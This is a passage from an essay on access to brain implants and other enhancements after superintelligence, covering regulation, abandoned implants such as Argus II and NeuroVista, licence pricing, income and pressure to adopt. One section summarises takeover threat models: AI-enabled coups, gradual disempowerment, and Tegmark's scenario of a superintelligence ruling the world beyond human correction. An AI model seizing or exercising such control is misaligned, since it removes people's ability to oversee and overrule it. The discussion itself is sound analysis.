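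Free choice with liability is the closest to Sandberg's ideal. It works well when harm appears quickly and has an obvious cause. But suppose 100,000 people buy an implant, and after ten years 1% of them suffer damage that costs $500,000 each. The damage would total $500 million, and the company that sold the implant may no longer exist. Compulsory insurance would help. It would cost an average of $5,000 per user before the insurer's expenses, but an insurer could set that price only if it already knew about the risk.

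Licensing seems the best of the four approaches for implants, because a regulator could approve a device for a few thousand adults, require the company to report what happened to them, and widen access as the evidence grew. It would also suit an enhancement whose value varies, since the regulator could set a maximum risk and let adults judge the benefit. But established companies might press for licence conditions that kept competitors out. Wearable devices need little more than ordinary consumer law and rules on data.

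Children need stricter rules than adults, whatever the law allows adults to do. Bostrom would give parents broad discretion over genetic enhancement but accepts that society may step in to prevent genuine harm. UNESCO advises against any non-therapeutic use of neurotechnology on children because their brains are still developing. The decision is harder if people can learn a new sense properly only before adolescence. Waiting until 18 would permanently remove that option, but allowing it earlier would let parents make a lasting choice for their child. It is better to delay brain surgery, though a child could wear a sensory belt because it can be taken off.

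### Travelling to get an implant

People could avoid their own country's rules by travelling abroad. Próspera, a semi-autonomous zone in Honduras with its own regulations, has already attracted customers for a gene therapy that is intended to build muscle and slow ageing but lacks FDA approval. The Honduran Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the law behind such zones was unconstitutional, but another country could offer similar terms. Montana passed a law in 2025 to license clinics that offer treatments after only the first stage of human trials.

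Customs officers can seize unapproved implants being shipped into a country, but they could hardly remove one from a traveller who had it implanted abroad. A strict ban would therefore stop only people who could not afford the trip, which would worsen the inequality Fukuyama warned about. It would also scatter users across foreign clinics, so nobody could count the complications. Governments could reduce the harm by treating returning patients without punishing them and asking them to join a safety register. They could also agree on common minimum standards, although a small country that earned money from implants would have a reason to stay out.

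### When an enhancement changes someone else

Morphological freedom gives Ana a right to change her own brain but not Ben's. If Ben agrees to receive words, he has not also agreed to receive moods or preferences. Bostrom's test of harm to others is too narrow here, because sending Ben an unwanted feeling of calm would wrong him even if it benefited him.

Existing law only partly covers brain implants that link two people. A regulator could approve each person's implant separately without anyone testing how the two work together. Implants that are safe alone could be dangerous in combination, as some drugs are, so a licence for linked devices should cover the pair.

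Data law fits even less well. The Chilean court could order Emotiv to delete Girardi's recordings because they were on a server. If Ben's memory had passed into Ana's brain, she would still remember it after every file was deleted, and no court should order her brain to be altered to remove it. If the memory included a secret of his sister's, a court could still forbid Ana to repeat it, as courts already do with confidential information, but the sister would first have to find out that Ana knew.

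## Who would control supply, price and upkeep

Where the law lets healthy adults have an implant, someone still has to sell it to them and maintain it for as long as it stays in the body. Superintelligence could make the device very cheap to produce, but a single company could still control its supply, price and upkeep.

### Why a cheap device could be out of reach

A patent lets its owner stop others from making an invention, usually for 20 years from filing. The owner can charge far more than the device costs to make, or refuse to sell it. Patents might matter less once inventing is easy, because a rival could use its own superintelligence to design a different device that did the same job. But a company whose AI was far ahead of everyone else's would hardly need patents, because nobody else could work out how to make its products.

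Energy and equipment could also be scarce. An implant uses little power, but the AI that designs it and fits it to each brain may use a lot. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. If computing power went to the highest bidder, fitting a decoder to a retired teacher's brain would have to compete with every other paid use of a superintelligence.

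After surgery, the user still needs software updates, spare parts and people who understand the device. *Neural Implants* (Saver and Saver, 2026) describes how more than 700 people wanted to keep using their stimulators for cluster headaches after Autonomic Technologies stopped its trials in 2019. The company would not let them adjust the proprietary software that the implants needed. They got access only after another company bought the rights and the FDA gave the device breakthrough status.

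### Second Sight

The Argus II gave crude sight to people with retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease that destroys the light-sensitive cells of the eye. Like the vision implants for the brain, it used a camera on glasses and a portable processor, but its 60 electrodes stimulated the retina. European regulators approved it in 2011 and the FDA in 2013, and more than 350 people received one. One of them, Terry Byland, said it helped him stay between the white lines of a pedestrian crossing.

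Its maker, Second Sight, told users by letter in July 2019 that it was ending production. It was moving on to Orion, its implant for the visual cortex. *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (Strickland and Harris, 2022) reports that the letter promised the same level of support for years to come and said the company had taken steps to secure future supplies. Second Sight ran out of money in March 2020. It laid off more than 80 of its 108 employees, as Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'* reports, and sold its equipment.

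Second Sight did not tell the users. Ross Doerr, who was expecting a software upgrade, found out when he rang his therapist and learned that she had just lost her job. He later struggled to get anyone to tell his dentist whether an X-ray was safe, and when his doctor wanted to check for a brain tumour, he could not find out whether he could have an MRI scan. Another user broke his processor and had to find a refurbished one by appealing to other people. Second Sight had some spare glasses and processors, but most users seem to have heard about them only after Strickland and Harris began asking questions.

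The company deserves most of the blame, because it made a specific promise and said nothing when it could no longer keep it. It is harder to blame anyone for the lack of money, and Byland himself said that the engineers had done their best until the funding dried up. The FDA had approved the device under an exemption for rare conditions, which requires a probable benefit that outweighs the risks, not proof of effectiveness. Approval did not require anyone to pay for the device's upkeep. Harris said it was legally unclear who was responsible for the users.

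In 2022 Second Sight merged with a company that makes drug implants. That company's chief executive, who was to lead the combined business, promised to try to act ethically towards existing users but called Second Sight's past "simply not relevant to the new future". The vision business became a subsidiary called Cortigent, which once had seven employees, according to MedTech Dive. In August 2026 Cortigent agreed to merge with ClearOne, a conferencing company that had sold its business and ended 2025 with $220,000 in unrestricted cash. Koff (2026), in *Orion Cortical Implant Finds Yet Another Home*, reports that the two companies hope to raise $10 million to $15 million, and thinks the Orion implant could need ten times as much to reach its first commercial sale.

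Another eye implant, PRIMA, did better after its French maker, Pixium Vision, went into liquidation. Science Corp bought the rights to it, as EMDT (2024) reported, and PRIMA went on sale in Europe in July 2026. It treats a different disease, so it does not help Argus II users. A buyer also has much more reason to acquire a product it can sell to new patients than to support an old one.

### Rita Leggett's implant

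Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, was one of 15 people who tested an implant from the Seattle company NeuroVista. In 2010 a surgeon laid a strip of 16 electrodes on the surface of her brain and connected it to a transmitter in her chest. Computers learned which patterns of activity came before her seizures. A handheld unit then showed a red light about 15 minutes before a seizure, giving her time to take medication. The Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life* reports that she had previously averaged three seizures a month and had none during the two-year trial. "We became one," she said of the device in Christine Kenneally's article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*

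Kenneally reports that the seizure-prediction implant worked remarkably well for three of the ten people who completed the trial. But Hannah Galvin hated hers. It flashed constantly because it was correctly predicting as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known about. She was relieved when it was removed.

NeuroVista spent $70 million on the technology and the trial, but investors were uneasy about a product that required opening the skull, and the company had closed by 2013. The husband of one trial participant, Leggett, was willing to take out a second mortgage to buy her implant. NeuroVista refused to sell it, partly because it contained proprietary parts, according to Saver and Saver. Leggett was the last participant to give up the device, and her seizures returned.

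The ethicist Marcello Ienca, who co-wrote a case report about Leggett, compares removing her implant to removing an organ without consent. He argues that if an implant has become part of someone's self, only medical necessity could justify taking it out against their wishes. Leggett herself wept when she told Kenneally how much she missed the device, but she was also grateful that those involved had been sympathetic and had let her keep it as long as possible.

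Ienca's rule would have spared her the surgery, but she would still have lost the implant's benefit, because the battery lasted about three years and, with the company gone, nobody could replace it or repair a broken wire. The strongest criticism of NeuroVista is that it had no arrangement to support participants if it failed, even though start-ups often run out of money.

The research continued without Leggett. Mark Cook, who had worked on the trial, co-founded Epiminder in 2018 to develop an implant that sits under the scalp but outside the skull. The FDA cleared it in April 2025 for continuous monitoring of brain activity, and BioWorld reports that Epiminder raised AU$125 million that December. Leggett's implant had already predicted her seizures, but in 2023 the University of Melbourne's *Monitoring epileptic seizures with an implantable device* described prediction as something the new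 implant would do "eventually".

### Support after a trial

*Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Post-Trial Access* (Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants almost always lose access to device maintenance when a trial ends. Insurers often refuse to pay because the device is experimental, and US courts have so far recognised no right to continued access.

Foulkes and colleagues consider brain implants a special case because they are invasive, can stay in for life, and may leave symptoms worse than before if stimulation stops. Saver and Saver disagree. They point out that people who lose access to an experimental drug can suffer just as badly, and fear that rules for neural implants alone would push companies towards other products. They would put the same duties on any technology that leaves trial participants dependent on it. This seems fairer, though it would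 still make trials more expensive.

Trial participants have now made their own proposals. The BCI Pioneers Coalition's *OUR BCI* (2026), published on 10 November, makes recommendations in 13 areas, including post-trial care. It calls for a binding code of practice so that ethics boards, funders and regulators can oversee trials effectively. Until there is one, it recommends that research teams write down who is responsible for what, by when, and with what money. The coalition also wants prospective participants to get help judging a trial's financial protections and post-trial plans before they join.

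Information alone would not be enough. Saver and Saver cite research in which some participants did not know what would happen to their care after the trial, although researchers had told them during the consent process. Written funding commitments would help even those who had forgotten. But the coalition's recommendations are voluntary and cover only research, so a healthy customer who bought an implant would have to rely on the contract and ordinary consumer law.

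### A cheap implant with an expensive licence

A company that stays in business can raise its price. Suppose it spends $500 making and fitting an implant, then about $6 a month running the software, which is roughly $10 a month per user over ten years. The company gives the implant away but charges a monthly licence fee, and the implant stops working if the user doesn't pay.

Of every 100 people who want one, 10 are rich and would each pay $2,000 a month. The other 90 have $100 a month left after rent and food, and would spend all of it on the implant. If the company has to charge everyone the same, its choice is between

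profit at $2,000 = 10 × ($2,000 − $10) = $19,900 a month

profit at $100 = 100 × ($100 − $10) = $9,000 a month

The company therefore charges $2,000, and 90 people go without something that would cost $10 a month to provide. Serving everyone would be more profitable only if the 90 could each pay more than $209. The company might also offer them a cheaper version in exchange for their brain data, which would bring in more customers but reduce those customers' privacy.

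Existing users are in a weaker position than new customers because they may have to pay for removal if they leave. Suppose an implant is worth $60 a month to a woman who already has one, and removing it would cost her $3,600, or $30 a month over ten years. If she would not want to leave a dead implant in her head, she is better off paying any fee up to $90 a month than leaving. A new customer would pay no more than $60. If the company had to remove the implant for free, she would leave if the fee rose above $60. If another firm could run the same implant for $15 a month, the company could charge little more than $15.

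### Income when AI does most of the work

Whether people could pay such fees would depend on where their money came from. Most adults now live mainly on wages or on pensions earned through work. If AI could do nearly every job for less, wages would fall towards the cost of using the AI, except where customers wanted a human. Falling prices would help, but not much with a licence fee that one company could set as it liked.

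Owners of capital would do much better, because income that used to go to workers would go to whoever owned the AI, chips, power stations and land. In the United States, the richest tenth of households already own roughly nine-tenths of company shares. If ownership stayed that concentrated, the market for implants could look a lot like the example above.

A government could instead tax this income and pay everyone an equal dividend:

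yearly dividend per person = share of output paid out × total output / population

The US produces about $30 trillion a year and has about 340 million people. Paying out a fifth of output would give each person about $17,600 a year, or $1,470 a month. If AI tripled output, the same share would come to $4,400 a month in today's money. Some of the increase would probably go to rent, because AI can't make more land where people want to live.

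A dividend would not control the licence fee either. If all 90 people in the example had another $200 a month, the company would have reason to serve them, but it could also charge $300. Much of the dividend would then go to the company's owners. Competition or price limits would let people keep more of it.

Under public provision, users would not pay a fee for the service themselves. A health service could buy implants for everyone and bargain hard as the only large customer, but officials would then decide which enhancements to fund. They might pay for better memory but not for a sense of magnetic north. A dividend would leave that choice to individuals, so it suits enhancements whose value varies from person to person. Public provision suits upkeep, which every user needs.

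### Who controls the superintelligence

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes several kinds of society that might emerge after superintelligence. They differ partly in who controls the superintelligence, which would also affect who could get an enhancement.

| Who is in control | Getting an enhancement | Refusing one | Leaving the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company or state | Could be free for everyone or reserved for supporters | Depends on the controller's restraint | No other supplier |
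| Several competing suppliers | Cheap for people with money to spend | Customers can say no, though rivals may gain an advantage | Possible if another firm can run the same implant |
| The AI itself | Depends on what the AI values | Safe only if it values consent | No other supplier, and no human can overrule it |

In a scenario Tegmark calls the "enslaved god", people confine a superintelligence and use it to produce technology and wealth, for good or ill depending on who they are. A single controller could quickly give everyone compatible implants at cost, but could also stop updating a critic's implants. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain why such power might be hard to resist. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate, but AI could do their work and be loyal to one person. The paper recommends giving several groups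 access to the most powerful systems, so that no small group has sole access.

Competition gives users the best chance of leaving a bad supplier. Tegmark's "libertarian utopia" relies on competition, and people and machines live side by side there under strong property rights. Some people live well because they sold land to machines for a permanent income. People with nothing to sell would be worse off, and Tegmark doubts that superintelligent machines would keep respecting human property.

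People could lose control even if nobody seized it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, spending and taxes. A state that got nearly all its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to citizens, as is true of some oil-rich states now. Dividends would be vulnerable too. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut it by about half. Alaskans can vote governors out, and the state also depends on most of them for work and spending. People who lived only on a dividend would have little besides their votes to protect it.

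In Tegmark's "benevolent dictator" scenario, a superintelligence runs the world and enforces a few universal rules. It divides the Earth into sectors with different ways of life, and people may move between them. Someone who wanted an implant could live where implants were common, and someone who objected could live elsewhere. This might offer more choice than a market in which most people could not afford implants. But if the AI banned links between minds because it judged them harmful, nobody could vote to lift the ban or find another supplier.

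Having several suppliers under enforceable public rules looks like the safest of these arrangements for users, provided everyone has some income and can switch suppliers. But competition between AI developers is also dangerous, because each may cut corners on safety to stay ahead. Users would be less exposed to these risks if their implants could keep working without the superintelligence that designed them. For example, a decoder that ran on the user's own device and followed published specifications would not need anyone's permission to start.

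### Keeping an implant working without its maker

Five remedies could reduce this dependence, and they would have helped Argus II users and Leggett in different ways.

| Remedy | Argus II users | Rita Leggett | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open standards | Other firms could have made glasses and processors | Another firm might have supplied a battery | An early standard can lock in a poor design |
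| Software and designs held in escrow | Engineers could have taken over the software | Someone could have kept the prediction program running | Useless without people who can understand and fund it |
| Repair rights | Anyone competent could have mended a processor | NeuroVista could not have used its proprietary parts to block repairs | A bad repair could injure the user |
| Guaranteed removal | A paid way out for those who wanted one | Not what she wanted | More surgery and the loss of the benefit |
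| Public supply | A public body could have taken over support | The same, if it had judged her benefit worth the cost | A government can withdraw support too |

Under escrow, an independent holder keeps the code and manuals and releases them if the maker closes or stops support. Escrow works best alongside repair rights, because the code is little use to an engineer who isn't legally allowed to change it. But neither would have let anyone repair a broken Argus II implant inside the eye.

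All five remedies cost money. A bankrupt company cannot support its implants, whatever it morally owes, as Anders Sandberg wrote in a blog post quoted by BioEdge (2026). Saver and Saver therefore want ethics boards to make sponsors post a bond, buy insurance or put money in a separate account before a trial starts, unless the board justifies an exception in writing. They acknowledge that this money may not secure continued support if few people know how to provide it, though it could pay for standard treatment.

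Upkeep, like testing, costs less per person when more users share it. A support team costing $1 million a year would cost 350 users about $2,900 each, but 100,000 users only $10. People with rare implants are therefore the most likely to lose support. A superintelligent AI could change this by maintaining old software for almost nothing, which would make it affordable to support even a single user. It would still need the code and the legal right to change it, and a surgeon would still have to replace a dying battery.

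Funding for removal needs its own guarantee, because a person who wants to leave a supplier may not want to switch to another. It should not depend on the company agreeing that the implant has failed, since Galvin's device was working correctly when she wanted it removed. Some enhancements could not be removed. A new pigment in the cells of the eye, for example, would probably be permanent, but it would also keep working without a licence, a battery or a company's support.

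## Pressure to adopt and freedom to refuse

A healthy adult might have legal, affordable access to an implant with guaranteed upkeep and still have little choice about whether to get one. If everyone else in her profession has the implant, she could lose her job if she refuses. If her friends use theirs to talk silently, she may miss most of the conversation. A law against forcing people to get implants would not help her, because nobody has forced her.

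Much of the pressure to adopt an enhancement comes from positional advantage, a benefit that exists only because others lack the enhancement. Once everyone has it, the advantage disappears, but the cost and the risk remain.

### The adoption game

Suppose two accountants, Maya and Tom, want the same promotion, and each could get an implant that improves memory. The money, the operation and the risk together count as a loss of 2. The implant also has a direct benefit of 1, because a better memory is useful whatever anyone else does. If only one of them gets it, that person gains a positional advantage of 3 and the other loses 3.

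| | Tom refuses | Tom adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Maya refuses | Both get 0 | Maya −3, Tom 2 |
| Maya adopts | Maya 2, Tom −3 | Both get −1 |

Maya does better by adopting whatever Tom does. She gets 2 instead of 0 if he refuses, and −1 instead of −3 if he adopts. Tom is in the same position, so they both get the implant and end at −1, when they could have stayed at 0 by both refusing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

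With b for the direct benefit, p for the positional advantage and c for the cost, there are two separate conditions:

adopting is better for each person if b + p > c

universal adoption is better for everyone than no adoption if b > c

People get trapped when b + p is greater than c but b alone is not. If the positional advantage is zero, the implant leaves its owner at −1 whatever the rival does, so neither accountant gets one and neither loses anything by refusing. If the positional advantage is 3 again but the direct benefit is 4, both adopt and end at 2, so they benefit even when everyone has the implant. Literacy is a bit like this, since it gives people an advantage over those who can't read but is well worth having anyway.

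That result assumes that everyone values the benefit equally. Suppose Tom hates the idea of a device in his head, so its direct benefit to him is 0. If Maya adopts, he gets −2 by adopting and −3 by refusing. He therefore adopts, and is worse off than if nobody had invented the implant. An enhancement that is good for most people can still leave a minority worse off whether they adopt it or refuse it.

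People can also feel pressure when the old way of doing things disappears. Some car parks already accept payment only through a phone app. Suppose a person without an implant loses 3x as shops and offices drop the alternatives, where x is the share of people who have adopted, and adopters gain no advantage over anyone. An adopter ends at −1, so adopting becomes the better choice once

3x > 1, or x > 1/3

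People can comfortably refuse an implant while fewer than a third of people have one. After that, each new adopter makes refusing harder for the rest, and everyone may end up with an implant that few wanted.

All these numbers are invented, and real enhancements combine the different kinds of benefit. A compass belt offers almost no positional advantage, while a memory implant bought for a competitive exam might offer little benefit beyond that advantage.

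### Work before and after superintelligence

Suppose an ordinary analyst writes 10 reports a week and an enhanced one writes 12. A firm that needs 120 reports a week can hire 12 ordinary analysts or 10 enhanced ones, so ordinary analysts have good reason to worry about their jobs. If AI then writes all 120 reports better, for less than one salary, the firm needs neither group. An implant would not save anyone's job, because even an enhanced analyst would be far slower than the AI. The positional advantage of having an implant at work falls to about zero, and so does the pressure to get one, although everyone now needs another source of income.

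Some customers might still want a human to do the work, and people would compete for those jobs. It is hard to predict whether that competition would push workers toward enhancement or away from it. Audiences, for example, might prefer a pianist who learned to play without an implant.

Pressure at work is therefore likely to be worst during a transition in which people still do most jobs and enhancement makes them more productive. In *The ethical, legal and social issues of neuroergonomics in the workplace*, Brandt-Rauf and Brandt-Rauf (2026) discuss wearable devices that monitor or stimulate workers' brains. They expect that employers could require workers to use such devices, or set working hours by measured mental effort. Employers and insurers might discriminate against workers who refused. Even without a requirement, workers might feel compelled to keep up with enhanced colleagues, robots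 or AI.

One study cited in the article found that magnetic stimulation reduced mental fatigue in nurses after a night shift. A hospital could offer such a device to help its nurses and later introduce longer shifts that they could hardly manage without it. An option could plausibly become a requirement this way, but the article doesn't measure how many workers feel such pressure now.

No implant has yet made a healthy person more productive, so workers will probably face pressure to use wearables first. AI may take over many jobs before implants are good enough to matter. Getting an implant for career reasons would then have been a poor decision, since a 30-year-old might earn more for three years and live with the device for another fifty.

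### Competition that would remain

Computers have played chess better than any human for about two decades, yet people still compete for the world title. Superintelligence could likewise remove a skill's economic value while people still want to outdo each other at it. Status and political office would still be scarce. A candidate who never forgot a voter's name might have an edge, although rivals could get much the same help from an AI adviser in an earpiece.

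The freedom to refuse may be harder to protect in personal relationships than at work, because an employment tribunal can order a company to treat a worker fairly, but no court could sensibly order people to stay friends. If one partner wants to share feelings through a link, the other's refusal could look like a lack of trust. A group of linked friends might stop explaining things aloud and unintentionally exclude a friend who has no link.

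For *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* (2025), Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues asked 33 participants from eight countries what problems military enhancement with AI might cause. The participants proposed 62 issues, which the project narrowed to 12. The participants thought coercion and consent would be among the most important in five to ten years.

Much of the debate has concerned compulsory enhancement, but Hereth and colleagues argue that soldiers may also face immense pressure when enhancement is optional. A soldier who refuses may fear losing a promotion, or comrades may see the refusal as disloyal. Seeming disloyal could be dangerous, because a soldier's safety sometimes depends on whether comrades are willing to give cover. The comrades may also have a fair complaint if an unenhanced soldier puts them at greater risk. The paper compares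 this with disputes over vaccine mandates in the armed forces.

The list reflects expert judgement, and participants scored issues partly for novelty, so it does not show how often soldiers feel pressured. Superintelligence could change the problem by replacing soldiers with machines in most fighting. If governments kept officers in charge of those machines, the officers might feel pressure to get implants to keep up. But an implant would not let them check decisions as fast as a superintelligence makes them. Slowing the decisions down would be a better way to keep people in control, though each side would fear that the other would not do the same.

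### Who wants an implant and who expects pressure

The most direct survey evidence on pressure is now several years old. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) asked Americans about brain chips that would let people process information faster and more accurately. Only 20% would want one and 78% would not. Yet 60% thought that if such chips became widespread, most people would feel pressure to get one. The two answers must overlap:

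78% + 60% − 100% = 38%

At least 38% of respondents therefore both rejected the implant and expected most people to feel pressure to have it. The question did not cover whether they would give in to that pressure themselves.

Later surveys covered other topics. *Computer chip technology* (Simeon, 2024) reports a YouGov poll across 17 countries and territories. *Community perspectives regarding brain-computer interfaces* (El-Osta, Al Ammouri and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of adults in the UK. *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices* (EconoTimes) describes a 2026 survey of 500 US consumers by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

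| Survey | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2022 | Would you want a brain chip to process information faster and more accurately? | 20% yes, 78% no |
| Pew Research Center, 2022 | If these chips became widespread, would most people feel pressure to get one? | 60% yes, 38% no |
| Simeon, 2024 | Would you consider getting a computer chip implanted in your brain? | 20% yes overall; 11% in the US and Britain, 38% in India |
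| El-Osta and colleagues, 2025 | Might brain-computer interfaces worsen inequality? Do they need strict regulation? | 40% agreed on inequality, 83% on regulation |
| EconoTimes, 2026 | Are you interested in non-invasive brain sensing for sleep, focus or mood? | 39% interested |

Pew named a benefit in its question, while YouGov asked only about a chip, so the fall from 20% to 11% in the United States does not show that implants became less popular. The 39% in the 2026 survey is higher, probably because the device needs no surgery. That survey also comes from an investor with a reason to look for new markets.

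YouGov (2025) asked 7,352 British adults about a science fiction scenario in which humanity becomes "a single connected mind", with no crime or conflict but no free will. Apparently 60% thought this would be worse than the present and 11% better. Because the scenario included the loss of free will, the answers are a poor guide to what people would think of a link they could switch off.

In *Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement* (Grinschgl, Kohlmeier and Neubauer, 2026), 197 people in Austria rated six ways of improving their thinking. Brain implants scored lowest, averaging 2.43, compared with 3.10 for drugs and 4.73 for memory training. Science fiction fans were somewhat more willing to use implants and the other low-effort methods.

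Social pressure can also work against people who want an enhancement. *The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation* (Wehrle, Krahnen and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which more than 2,300 Germans read or watched descriptions of brain-computer interfaces. Participants' moral judgements accounted for the effects of a device's purpose and the ability it improved on their willingness to use it. The same questionnaire measured both the judgements and the willingness, so it is hard to tell which caused the other. Earlier research cited in the paper found that people gave users of cognitive enhancement less credit for their achievements. Early adopters might therefore hide their implants. If implants later became common, people who refused them might have to explain why.

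People's reluctance to get implants today is a weak guide to what they would do once implants were common. In the adoption game, Maya and Tom would both get the implant, even though both would honestly tell a pollster that they preferred a world without it.

### People who value life as it is

Some people would refuse an enhancement even if it were safe and free. Pew Research Center found that 63% of Americans thought brain chips for faster thinking would be "meddling with nature" and cross a line. The share was 81% among the highly religious. Others might refuse because they like the mind they have.

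Refusing a technology is easier in a group. Amish communities in the United States decide together which ones to accept, and they can live without many technologies partly because they have their own schools and businesses. An accountant who turned down an implant alone would have no such community to rely on. But a group that protects its members from outside pressure can also put heavy pressure on those who want to choose differently.

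Disability advocates have long argued that disability depends partly on surroundings. Stairs keep a wheelchair user out of a building only if there is no ramp. By the same reasoning, a healthy person could become disabled without any change in their body if offices and schools began to assume that everyone could receive silent messages.

The dispute over cochlear implants shows how personal choices can affect a whole community. Many Deaf people see themselves as a linguistic minority with its own signed languages, and do not think they need a cure. After the FDA approved cochlear implants for children in 1990, the US National Association of the Deaf condemned the decision. In 2000 it softened its position, respecting parents' right to choose but still rejecting the idea that deaf people need fixing.

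One of the community's fears was that it would shrink. If most deaf children grow up without signing, there are fewer friends to sign with and less demand for signing schools. Families who choose implants don't intend this. They choose them for a good reason, because hearing speech is a large direct benefit. Teaching implanted children to sign as well would protect both this benefit and the signing community better than asking families to refuse implants. An unenhanced minority could slowly lose company and institutions in the same way, even if nobody violated its members' rights.

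Disabled people differ in what they want from neurotechnology. Nesta's *A citizens' jury exploring public views on neurotechnology and neurodata* describes a discussion among 20 members of the UK public over two weeks in March 2026. Some jurors, especially neurodivergent ones, hoped that devices could transform how people learn. Others feared that employers and schools would force everyone into a narrow range of "normal" brain activity.

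### Parents choosing for children

Parents who would never get an implant themselves might get one for their child, because they fear that the child will fall behind children who have one. They are deciding for the child, who will live with most of the drawbacks. If a selective school has 100 places, it can still admit only 100 children even if every applicant is enhanced.

Waiting until the child can decide can itself affect the outcome. Cochlear implants, for example, help most with spoken language when children get them in the first few years of life. More than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, so the parents who decide usually have little experience of Deaf life.

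The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning that parents should not close off important choices the child could make as an adult. This right supports giving a deaf child both an implant and a signed language. The case for waiting until adulthood is much stronger with a new sense, even one that only a young brain could learn properly, because a child without it would still have every normal human ability. Schools could make waiting easier by not rewarding enhancement in admissions.

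### Protecting the freedom to refuse

Some US states have already banned employers from requiring workers to have microchips or other implants, as Pew Research Center notes. Such a ban stops an employer from demanding an implant, but not from paying more to people who have one. In the original game, adopting lowers Maya's payoff by 2 and directly raises it by 1, so she will adopt unless the positional advantage falls below 1. A law that halved that advantage from 3 to 1.5 would not change her decision.

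Existing disability law would probably not protect unenhanced workers. US law protects people whose impairment substantially limits them compared with most people. A healthy worker with an ordinary memory has no impairment, even if all her colleagues remember far more. Legislators would have to explicitly protect unenhanced people, much as a 2008 US law bars employers from using genetic information in hiring. They could allow exceptions where an employer showed that nobody could do the job safely without the enhancement.

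Brandt-Rauf and Brandt-Rauf find that coerced enhancement has attracted much less legal attention than the privacy of brain data. The proposed MIND Act mentions opt-in consent, but Nesta's jurors doubted that workers or pupils could easily withdraw consent they had given to someone with power over them. A stronger rule would keep employers from learning who had opted in, although employers might still guess this from people's work.

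Public services can do more to keep ordinary alternatives available. If courts, hospitals and tax offices always accept speech and writing, people without implants lose little there, however many others adopt them. Superintelligence should make this cheap, since AI could translate between silent messages and printed forms. The law would need to require equal waiting times, or the ordinary service could become so slow that people felt forced to get implants. These protections would work best if they began before most people had adopted implants and officials had started to close the alternatives.

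Limits that bind all competitors can remove the trap. If Maya and Tom's profession fined anyone with the implant 2.5 points, adopting would leave each of them half a point worse off than refusing, whatever the other did. Both would then refuse and stay at 0 instead of ending at −1. Chess already has a similar rule that forbids players from consulting a computer during a game. But if the implant's direct benefit were 4, an effective ban would keep both at 0 when each could have had 2. Agreed limits therefore suit enhancements whose value is mostly positional.

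Limiting the use of an enhancement is often enough. An exam board could require candidates to switch off their implants during a three-hour exam, and candidates could use them freely the rest of the time. This would not work for an enhancement that permanently changed the brain, and examiners would need a reliable way to check that a device was off.

Agreements between armies to limit enhancement would be much harder to enforce than the rules of chess, because no authority can expel a country from a war the way a federation can expel a cheat. Scans can reveal metal electrodes, but few governments would let a rival scan their soldiers' heads, and genetic changes to brain cells might be very difficult to find. States could still agree not to punish soldiers who refuse enhancement. Keeping that promise might mean giving up some military advantage, so governments would be most likely to accept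 it for enhancements that added little to what their machines could already do.

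## Informed consent, reversal and protection from tampering

A patient who agrees to a knee operation will probably judge the result by much the same values as before. A brain implant might change a person's values, so they could have good reasons to refuse it today and still sincerely defend it after a year of use. Understanding the medical risks would not be enough for them to decide which of the two judgements to trust.

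### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something they could not have learned without it and also changes their core preferences. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* gives becoming a parent as an example that does both, and tasting durian for the first time as one that only teaches something new. A new sense would probably teach a person something new and might also change their core preferences.

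Paul argues that such experiences defeat the usual method of making a rational choice, which is to compare options by

expected value = sum of (probability of each outcome × its value)

The value of living with a new sense depends largely on what the experience is like, which a person without the sense does not know. Their preferences may also change, so they may later value living with it differently than they do today.

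The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* collects the main replies. Harman points out that people can learn a good deal about an experience in advance, for example by helping to raise a much younger sibling before having a child. This reply is weakest for a wholly new sense, because nothing in the person's past closely resembles it. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa rely on other people's reports. They imagine a box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience that they cannot describe. Looking seems sensible, even though you don't know what you will see. Paul objects that an authentic choice has to rest on the chooser's own valuation rather than other people's.

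For most implants, other users' reports would still be good evidence. But they help only if satisfaction depends on whether the implant improved people's lives:

odds that it is good after one satisfied report = odds before × P(satisfied if good) / P(satisfied if bad)

If a good infrared implant would satisfy 90% of users and a bad one 30%, each independent report of satisfaction triples the odds that the implant is good. But an implant that produces contentment directly might satisfy 95% of users whether it is good or bad, so these reports would not change the odds. Even a million of them would be no evidence that the implant had improved anything except contentment.

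Richard Pettigrew proposes giving weight to both present and future preferences. Suppose Nadia is considering an implant that would make her much calmer. She now rates life with it as 4 points worse than life without it, but afterwards she would rate it 6 points better. If w is the weight on her present view,

value of adopting = −4w + 6(1 − w)

The result is positive whenever w is below 0.6. Paul replies that this treats Nadia's future self like a third party, and that the two ratings may not share a common scale. The second objection is serious, because the calculation depends on comparing a 4 from one Nadia with a 6 from another.

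Edna Ullmann-Margalit offers more practical advice, suggesting that people facing such choices aim to be reasonable by taking smaller steps they can reverse. Agnes Callard likewise describes people growing into values they only partly grasp at first, as someone learning to appreciate wine does. Both approaches suit an implant with adjustable settings, but a person's values could drift over many small steps. If each of ten steps preserved 90% of what Nadia cared about, she would finish with about 35% of it, and might have approved every step.

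### Whether the original person would survive

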